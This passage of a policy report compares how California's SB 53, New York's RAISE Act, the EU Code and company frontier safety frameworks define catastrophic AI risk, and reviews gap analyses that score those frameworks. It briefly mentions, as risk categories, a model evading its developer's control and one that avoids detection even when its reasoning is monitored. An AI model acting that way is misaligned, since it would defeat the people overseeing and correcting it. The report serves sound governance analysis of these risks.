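American state laws use a closed list instead. The State of California's *California Senate Bill 53* (2025), known as SB 53, covers foreseeable and material risks that a frontier model will materially contribute to a catastrophe. A catastrophe means death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage to or loss of property. The harm must come from a single incident in which the model does at least one of the following:

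- gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carries out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or does something else without such oversight that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it
- evades the control of its developer or user

Manipulation is not on this list. If a political party used a model to mislead millions of voters, that would not count as a catastrophic risk under the law, however much it affected the election.

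SB 53 also excludes risks from information that people could find in much the same form from a source other than a foundation model, the law's term for a general-purpose model trained on broad data. A developer therefore can't use this exception by showing that a rival's chatbot gives the same instructions, which avoids part of the problem with marginal risk.

Another exclusion covers lawful activity by the federal government. This exclusion would matter a great deal if a president used AI to concentrate power legally.

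An earlier version of New York's bill used a different definition. It covered "critical harm", which meant death or serious injury to at least 100 people or at least $1 billion in damage, according to TechRepublic's *RAISE Act*. The governor then reportedly threatened to veto the bill or replace its whole text with California's law. The compromise replaced much of the text but kept several of New York's provisions, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

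The New York State Senate's amended *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* defines catastrophic risk almost word for word as California does, with the same thresholds of 50 casualties and $1 billion in damage. The casualty threshold is lower than in the earlier bill. A fall in a company's share value does not count towards the damage. The governor signed the original act in December 2025 and the amendments in March 2026, according to AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments (S 8828)* (2026). Enforcement starts in January 2027.

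### A cyberattack that causes $5 billion in damage

Suppose a cyberattack on widely used payment software destroys data and steals money, causing $5 billion in losses but no deaths or injuries. Whether a developer must plan for this kind of harm depends on which document applies and, under two of the documents, on who was in charge of the attack.

| Document | Criminals direct the attack with a model's help | The model attacks without meaningful human oversight |
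|---|---|---|
| European Code | Covered, if the attack is sophisticated | Covered, if the attack is sophisticated |
| California's SB 53 | Not covered | Covered |
| New York's RAISE Act | Not covered | Covered |
| OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework | Covered | Covered |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | Below its definition of severe harm | Below its definition of severe harm |

The European Code sets no damage figure, but an attack of this size would almost certainly count as large-scale. The Code covers models that help people carry out such attacks as well as models that act alone. A developer would mainly have to assess whether a model could make the attack much easier or much more damaging.

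In California and New York, the damage is five times the threshold, but the model must also have acted without meaningful human oversight. The attack meets the definition if the criminals told the model to steal as much as it could and left it alone for a week, but not if they chose the targets and supervised each step. Many real attacks would fall somewhere in between. For example, a criminal might approve a plan on Monday and check the results on Friday. Neither law defines "meaningful", so it is unclear whether such an attack would count.

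The definition treats weapons differently. A model that gives a terrorist expert help with a nerve agent can meet it even if the terrorist makes every decision, but a model that gives a criminal equally good help with malware can't. This distinction makes sense if legislators were mainly worried about models that act on their own, but victims lose just as much when a person directs the attack.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework defines severe economic harm as hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, so it would take at least 20 such attacks to reach that scale. But OpenAI's cyber thresholds depend on what a model can do, so a model that could carry out this attack might still reach the High level and need safeguards. The definition therefore affects which risk categories OpenAI chooses more than how it applies their thresholds.

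OpenAI uses a much lower threshold in its separate legal document, which covers risks of more than $1 billion in damage or losses from a single incident. A single incident that caused $5 billion in losses would therefore count as severe in one OpenAI document but not in the other. The legal document's cyber category also includes attacks that people direct.

If the $5 billion came instead from ten unrelated attacks that cost $500 million each, no single incident would pass the $1 billion threshold in either state law. The European Code might still cover the attacks, because it doesn't require the harm to come from one incident.

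### Why Anthropic and OpenAI have two documents

Anthropic published its legal document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, on 19 December 2025, less than two weeks before SB 53 took effect. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025) reported that Anthropic was the first major AI company to publish such a plan. OpenAI followed with its Frontier Governance Framework in May 2026. Both companies kept their voluntary frameworks, which list different risks from the legal documents.

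| Risk | Anthropic, voluntary | Anthropic, legal | OpenAI, voluntary | OpenAI, legal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological weapons | Yes | Yes | Tracked | Yes |
| Nuclear and radiological weapons | No threshold | Yes | Research only | Named, but without levels of their own |
| Cyberattacks | No separate threshold | Yes | Tracked | Yes |
| Misalignment or loss of control | Yes | Yes | Some parts, research only | Yes, though mostly exploratory |
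| Automated AI research | Yes | Not listed separately | Tracked | Part of loss of control |
| Harmful manipulation | No | Yes, in a later description | No | Named, but without levels |

Anthropic's legal document adds the most to the company's voluntary policy. The policy has no threshold specifically for cyberattacks, for example, but the legal document covers them. Anthropic did not mention manipulation when it announced the legal document, but it now lists manipulation among the risks the document covers. The company may have added the risk later, or its original summary may have been incomplete.

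OpenAI's legal document goes further than its voluntary one on loss of control. It has three tiers that take into account a model's ability to work alone and to deceive people. A model reaches the middle tier if it does long, complex tasks roughly as well as an expert and can reliably avoid detection, even when people monitor its written reasoning. OpenAI warns that these tiers may change substantially, except where they concern AI self-improvement.

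The extra coverage of nuclear weapons is mostly nominal. OpenAI names them in the legal document because they belong to the CBRN category, but its upper two tiers describe only biological and chemical threats.

Both companies say they keep two documents so that their own policies can differ from the law. Anthropic wants its voluntary policy to reflect what it considers best practice, even where that goes beyond legal requirements. OpenAI describes the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach and says the legal document applies the relevant parts to specific rules. It also wants to use its own definition of catastrophic risk, independent of the computing power thresholds that determine which models the laws cover.

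Legal risk is another, less flattering reason, though neither company gives it. California and New York require large developers to comply with the frameworks they publish under these laws, so a company could face penalties for breaking an ambitious promise in its legal document. Putting the promise in a voluntary document lets the company aim higher with less legal risk, but it also gives outsiders less power to hold the company to it.

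Google appears to use one document for both purposes. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a post by a GovAI researcher, tentatively welcomes this and considers Anthropic's and OpenAI's separate documents unnecessary. The post also praises Google for describing its procedures more clearly, because this helps readers see how the company carries out some of its legal duties.

The argument for a single document is stronger when the lists differ. Someone who read only Anthropic's voluntary policy could reasonably conclude that the company had no formal process for cyber risks. Even after reading both of OpenAI's documents, a reader would still have to work out which definition of severe harm applied to a particular release. A company could avoid this confusion by publishing one list that marked which commitments were required by law and which were voluntary.

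### Has manipulation returned to OpenAI's list?

OpenAI dropped persuasion from its voluntary framework in 2025, so its legal document is a good test of whether the European Code has widened coverage. The document names harmful manipulation, including influence operations and election interference. But its section on risk tiers describes three levels each for cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control, and none for manipulation. OpenAI says only that its approach is exploratory.

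OpenAI also estimates the probability and severity of harm for the other three categories but not yet for manipulation, which it prefers to handle mainly by monitoring after release. For each risk a developer identifies, the Code calls for such monitoring as well as background research, tests of the model, an account of how the harm could happen, and an estimate of the risk.

OpenAI may be doing more than this document shows, because it is a public summary of the framework that OpenAI uses for the Code. Companies that follow the Code must give the full version to the EU's AI Office. On the public evidence, though, OpenAI has put manipulation back on a list of risks without deciding how persuasive a model must be before the company acts differently.

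The two definitions of manipulation differ as well. OpenAI's examples are organised campaigns, which its investigators might detect by looking for suspicious accounts. The Code also highlights long conversations in which people don't realise that a model is influencing them. These conversations are closer to the experiments in which AI models beat expert human persuaders, and a company would find them harder to detect by looking for coordinated accounts.

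### Has law widened the list or fixed it?

European law seems to have widened the range of risks that frameworks cover. The Code appeared in July 2025. Google had added harmful manipulation to its framework by that September, and in June 2026 xAI replaced its two broad categories with four that closely match the Code's. OpenAI and Anthropic now name all four of the Code's categories in their legal documents. The timing doesn't prove that the Code caused every change. But OpenAI explicitly links its legal document to European and Californian law, and California's SB 53 doesn't mention manipulation, which suggests that OpenAI included it because of the Code.

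The Code's four risks are very similar to those in OpenAI's first framework, from December 2023, which covered cybersecurity, CBRN weapons, persuasion and model autonomy. The Code has therefore partly restored an old industry list. This can be useful because a company that follows the Code has to keep assessing all four risks and can't drop one whenever it likes, as it could under a voluntary framework.

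The American laws mostly turned existing practice into a legal duty. SB 53 describes voluntary frameworks as an established industry best practice. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the Washington think tank CSIS, found that the most ambitious state bills had failed, while modest ones that mirrored what companies already did had become law. Anthropic's proposal for a federal law also reflects existing practice. Its examples of serious risks are CBRN weapons and misaligned autonomous models, both of which Anthropic already assessed.

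These laws set the damage threshold at $1 billion, about a hundredth of the smallest loss that would meet OpenAI's voluntary definition. But the lower threshold widens coverage only for the kinds of harm the laws list.

California's list may also be slow to change. Each year, the state's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions of the models and companies that SB 53 covers, but the law doesn't require it to review the definition of catastrophic risk. By contrast, the office that runs New York's programme can recommend changes to any part of that state's act in its annual report, starting in 2028.

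The European process for finding other risks is the most likely way for the list to grow, though neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has named a fifth category in the public descriptions of its legal document. Developers that follow the Code must consider relevant information from the AI Office when they list candidate risks. The AI Office could therefore ask all of them to consider concentration of power without waiting for a new version of the Code. Each company would still decide whether the risk was systemic, but it would have to explain its decision to a regulator.

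## What outside comparisons find missing

A developer can assess every risk that a law names and still overlook a serious one. Outside researchers look for such omissions using gap analysis. They compare safety frameworks with a longer list of risks, or with the methods other industries use to find risks, and report what the frameworks leave out.

### How a gap analysis works

The researcher chooses a reference list of risks, decides what counts as covering a risk, codes the documents and adds up the results. Each step can change which risks appear to be missing.

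Meta's framework covers cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons, which is more than the two risks on G42's initial list. Of the four risks in the European Code, it covers cyberattacks and part of the chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) category, but not loss of control or manipulation. It would cover very little of a list that also included discrimination, lost privacy and unemployment.

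The findings depend just as much on how the researcher defines coverage. OpenAI names nuclear weapons in its framework but sets no threshold for them, so they count as covered only if the researcher accepts a mention without a threshold.

Whether a comparison finds a gap can also depend on which document it uses. Anthropic's voluntary policy has no separate threshold for cyberattacks, but the company's legal document covers them. A comparison based only on headings may also miss risks described under them. Meta has no category for fraud, but its cyber section includes widespread economic damage from large-scale scams as one of its disasters.

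A simple count of the risks covered gives every risk equal weight. A framework that covered only the five deadliest risks on a list of ten would score 50 per cent, the same as one that covered only the five mildest.

### Twelve frameworks, 65 criteria

The most detailed comparison is *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, by Stelling, Murray and colleagues at SaferAI, an organisation that rates how AI companies manage risk. They published it in December 2025 and revised it in March 2026.

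Researchers scored the frameworks of the twelve companies in METR's survey on 65 criteria, which they adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria fall into four equally weighted groups: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them and governing the process. A company could receive 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 or 100 per cent on each criterion. A firm promise earned more than a statement that the company "may" do something. One researcher scored the first three groups and another scored governance, then two more checked the results for consistency.

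Three of the criteria bear most directly on which risks a framework covers. The first is whether it includes the main risks in the research literature, which Stelling and colleagues list as cyberattacks, CBRN weapons, manipulation, and loss of control, including automated AI research. The second is whether the company justifies what it leaves out. The third is whether it commits to looking for unknown risks before release. The table has a separate score for looking for new risks after release.

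| Developer | Known risks covered | Omissions justified | Search for unknown risks before release | Search for new risks after release | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 50% | 25% | 0% | 5% | 34% |
| OpenAI | 75% | 50% | 0% | 10% | 33% |
| G42 | 25% | 25% | 7% | 25% | 24% |
| Meta | 25% | 10% | 0% | 63% | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | 75% | 10% | 0% | 10% | 20% |
| Microsoft | 25% | 0% | 0% | 10% | 18% |
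| Amazon | 25% | 0% | 10% | 5% | 18% |
| xAI | 50% | 0% | 0% | 5% | 16% |
| NVIDIA | 25% | 10% | 7% | 5% | 16% |
| Magic | 50% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 11% |
| Naver | 25% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 10% |
| Cohere | 10% | 10% | 0% | 25% | 8% |

These scores describe the frameworks of 2025. Stelling and colleagues used Anthropic's version 2.2, Google's version 3.0 and xAI's August 2025 document, which the companies have since replaced. They also considered Anthropic's new legal document, but scored the voluntary policy because they found it more comprehensive. The voluntary policy may have more comprehensive procedures, but the legal document now covers a wider range of risks, so Anthropic might have scored more than 50 per cent for coverage if they had used it.

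Coverage has little effect on the overall scores, because the criterion on known risks accounts for only 5 per cent of the total (a quarter, times 40 per cent, times a half). If Meta had scored 75 per cent for coverage, like Google, its overall score would have risen by only 2.5 points. This helps explain how Meta finished just ahead of Google despite a much shorter list of risks. AI Lab Watch, which also considers what companies do outside their frameworks, gave Google 20 per cent and Meta 5 per cent.

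There is also a possible conflict of interest, which Stelling and colleagues disclose. SaferAI helped G42 write its framework, and G42 came third.

### Why Meta scored 25 per cent for coverage

Meta lost marks because its list left out nuclear and radiological weapons, manipulation, loss of control and automated AI research. It also cited no literature to explain its choice of risks.

Meta published tests for including a risk, which are much like OpenAI's five but without a separate test of measurability. Stelling and colleagues gave Meta only 10 per cent for justifying its omissions, because it never explained which test each omitted risk failed. They point out that OpenAI tracks AI research automation under nearly the same tests. So the tests alone can't explain why Meta omits it, and Meta must have judged this risk differently from OpenAI.

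The scoring is not always consistent, however. Amazon also received 25 per cent for coverage, although its framework includes automated AI research as well as cyberattacks and CBRN weapons. The written explanation counts nuclear and radiological risks as missing, even though it lists CBRN weapons among Amazon's thresholds. This looks like a mistake, and Amazon probably deserved a higher mark than Meta. Google's 10 per cent for justifying its omissions also seems harsh, since it was the only company to cover all four suggested areas and so had little to justify.

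Readers can find such problems because Stelling and colleagues published quotations and reasoning for all 780 scores. They also acknowledge that reasonable people would sometimes score the same passage differently, so a gap of 25 points between two companies may overstate the difference between them.

### Who promises to look for unknown risks?

Nine of the twelve companies scored zero on committing to look for unknown risks before release, and none scored more than 10 per cent. Collman and colleagues had already criticised frameworks for assuming that developers know which risks matter. These scores suggest the problem extends well beyond the five documents they reviewed.

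To score well, a company would have to commit to open-ended red teaming, in which testers explore a model without a fixed list of dangers. It would also have to describe the testers' expertise and how much time and access they would get. Amazon scored 10 per cent, mainly for saying that its red teamers were "critical in surfacing early insights" into new capabilities.

A score of zero doesn't prove that a company lacks the practice. Anthropic, for example, described open-ended red teaming in a 2022 research paper but received no credit because the practice was not in its framework. Stelling and colleagues could not tell whether Anthropic still did it. Scoring only the framework makes sense for measuring what a company has promised, since a company can drop an unpromised practice without telling anyone.

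Meta's zero is harder to defend. Its framework provides for an exercise to look for novel risks if the company expects a model to far exceed current abilities. Stelling and colleagues quote this passage when they score Meta's account of how harm could happen, but not when they score its search for unknown risks. The exercise consists of workshops with experts, not open-ended testing of the model, so it would not earn full marks, but it seems to deserve more than zero. Meta also scored far higher than any other company for its plans to add new risks to its assessments after release.

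The finding is therefore sound for most companies, but it depends partly on treating open-ended testing as the main way to search for dangers. Workshops, reviews of new research and studies of how customers use a model could each reveal a danger that the others miss.

### Comparing frameworks with safety standards

Researchers can start with the steps that safety standards require rather than with a list of risks. Marta Ziosi of Oxford University co-wrote a 2025 study of this kind, which compared frontier AI practice with mature standards in healthcare and other sectors and found gaps in the guidance for AI. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) extends this work to each stage of managing a risk, from planning to mitigation.

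Under safety standards, a company should first state what its product is for, who will probably use it and in what conditions, and then consider how people could foreseeably misuse it. Ziosi and colleagues find that most organisations do not systematically list such misuses for AI. Safety frameworks usually start instead with a catastrophe and the abilities a model would need to cause it.

Grok's image editor is a tool for altering photos on a social network. A team that began by looking at the product would probably have thought of fake nudes right away, while a team that began with catastrophes would have had little reason to examine the editor.

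Existing standards are also incomplete, because standards bodies wrote most of their AI-specific guidance for narrow systems, which do one task, such as reading X-rays. Nobody can list all the uses of a general-purpose model, let alone all the misuses. Ziosi and colleagues therefore distinguish three kinds of gap: those where the science is unsettled, those where a company's practice conflicts with established standards, and those where everyone agrees on what to do but companies haven't done it. OpenAI's lack of a nuclear threshold belongs mostly to the first kind. Meta's failure to explain its omissions is closer to the third, because an explanation requires no new science.

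They also warn that an area may have few known problems only because researchers don't yet understand it well enough to criticise it. Gap analysis in general has the same problem, because a reference list compiled from existing research will rarely include a risk that researchers have neglected.

These comparisons are not fully independent. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI co-wrote both the study by Stelling and colleagues and the 2026 paper by Ziosi and colleagues, and he helped write the earlier proposal from which Stelling and colleagues took their criteria. Agreement between the two papers is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between papers by unconnected researchers would be.

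### Mapping three frameworks onto a broad list of risks

The AI Risk Repository, a database from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), is a much broader reference list that sorts risks from the research literature into seven domains. The table below maps the voluntary frameworks of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic onto those domains. The count was made for this report as an illustration and has not been published by MIT or anyone else.

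"Threshold" means the company has set a threshold for at least one risk in the domain. "Mention" means the framework refers to such a risk without setting a threshold for it. The count covers only the frameworks' risk categories, the reasons for them and the safeguards they require, so a search of every sentence might find a few more mentions.

| Domain and examples | OpenAI (April 2025) | Google (April 2026) | Anthropic (July 2026) |
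|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination and toxicity: biased decisions, abusive content | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |
| Privacy and security: leaked personal data, attacks on AI systems | Mention | Mention | Mention |
| Misinformation: false answers that people believe | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |
| Malicious actors: weapons, cyberattacks, fraud, propaganda | Threshold | Threshold | Threshold |
| Human-computer interaction: overreliance, loss of autonomy | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |
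| Socioeconomic and environmental harms: unemployment, concentrated power | Nothing | Mention | Nothing |
| AI system safety and failures: misalignment, dangerous abilities, unreliability | Threshold | Threshold | Threshold |

Of the 21 entries, 6 are thresholds, 4 are mentions and 11 are neither. Each company sets thresholds in the same two of the seven domains.

Several entries could reasonably be different. All three companies are recorded as mentioning privacy and security because they protect their models' weights from theft. But they treat this as a safeguard, not a risk category, so a stricter coder would enter "nothing" for all three and raise the number of "nothing" entries to 14. Google's mention of socioeconomic harm is also slight, only a remark that automated AI research may heighten structural risks. Including Cohere and NVIDIA would add mentions of discrimination, but no thresholds.

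The bigger problem is that the domains are too broad. Google's threshold for harmful manipulation does not change the count, because the malicious actors domain already has thresholds for weapons and cyberattacks. For the same reason, OpenAI's entries would not have changed when it dropped persuasion in 2025. The table also lists all three companies as having a threshold in the domain that includes fraud and fake sexual images, although none of their thresholds concerns either.

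Counting the risk categories a framework covers can also miss changes within a category. Version 2.0 of Google's framework defined the acceleration of AI research partly by an example, twice the rate of progress in 2020–2024. Stelling and colleagues noticed that version 3.0 changed this to "historical rates" and merged two cyber thresholds into one. Both versions covered both risks, but version 3.0 made it harder for outsiders to tell when a model had reached a threshold.

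### Is a list of all AI risks a fair test?

The main objection to such a table is that a framework should not be faulted for omitting risks it was not meant to cover. Amazon says its framework is for severe risks that are unique to frontier models and need specialised tests and safeguards. Meta argues that starting from catastrophic outcomes lets it concentrate on the most urgent ones rather than spread its efforts across many theoretical risks.

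The 11 entries of "nothing" in the MIT table don't show that a company neglects those harms, because it may deal with biased answers or leaked data outside its safety framework. The Future of Life Institute's 2026 index avoids this problem by grading current harms separately from safety frameworks, so a company can do badly on one without automatically losing marks on the other.

The World Internet Conference's November 2026 report also supports the objection. It groups frontier risks by impact and rates the evidence for each group. The last column of the table below compares these groups with the frameworks of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic.

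| Impact group | Evidence, according to the report | Treatment in the three frameworks |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse and crime | Many incidents, growing rapidly | Thresholds for weapons and, at OpenAI and Google, major cyberattacks; none for everyday fraud |
| Information integrity | False and synthetic content continues to spread | Partly within Google's manipulation threshold |
| Critical systems | More high-risk uses, with a rising risk of failure and overreliance | No threshold for ordinary failures |
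| Social cognition and structure | Long-term effects still emerging | A brief reference by Google |
| Catastrophic and existential | Little real-world exposure; mostly tests and expert opinion | The main focus |

The frameworks therefore concentrate on the group with the least evidence of harm so far. That is reasonable for a document about disasters too severe to learn about through trial and error, though it would be odd for a company's whole safety programme. The report itself reserves capability thresholds for harms that could be widespread and hard to reverse. It recommends rapid containment for frequent but localised harms and routine management for minor problems.

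The objection is much weaker against Stelling and colleagues. Every risk on their reference list could be severe, and they also give credit to a company that leaves one out for a good reason. Meta could therefore have raised its score by justifying its omissions, without adding any categories. Developers can leave out minor risks, but they should be able to explain why they left out potentially severe ones.

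### What is still missing if only severe risks count?

Some gaps remain even by the developers' own standards. The voluntary frameworks of OpenAI and Anthropic still have no thresholds for nuclear weapons or manipulation. The nuclear gap is clearer, because it is still uncertain whether persuasion could cause large-scale harm. Meta's framework also omits loss of control, at least in the version that Stelling and colleagues scored.

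The frameworks name other risks but contain little to address them. Measures to show that a model is safe despite dangerous abilities matter most for loss of control, and the median score for them was 6 per cent. Companies mostly described research they planned to do. A comparison that checked only whether frameworks named loss of control would have found no gap at many of these companies.

Stelling and colleagues' own reference list also leaves out some severe risks. A company could get full marks for coverage without considering whether its executives might use a model to seize power, what thousands of cooperating agents might do, or how ordinary failures might affect critical systems. The World Internet Conference cites a warning from the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, that generative AI depends on a small number of suppliers. If many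 banks relied on the same model for essential work, one fault could disrupt all of them at once, even without an attack or a misaligned model.

Anthropic's threshold for systems that people rely on heavily comes closest to covering this last risk, but it applies to misaligned systems, not ones that simply make mistakes. A capability threshold would be a poor fit for the risk anyway, because a weaker model might make more mistakes. A limit on how many essential services could depend on one model would be more useful, though a single developer might not know enough about its customers to enforce it.

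Developers can explain why they omit a risk without doing the research needed to add it. OpenAI scored highest for explaining its omissions, at only 50 per cent. Cohere explained why it left out nuclear weapons and autonomous replication, arguing that studies of these dangers lacked mature methods and clear threat models. But it didn't specify what evidence would lead it to include them, so outsiders can't tell whether the research published since then is enough.
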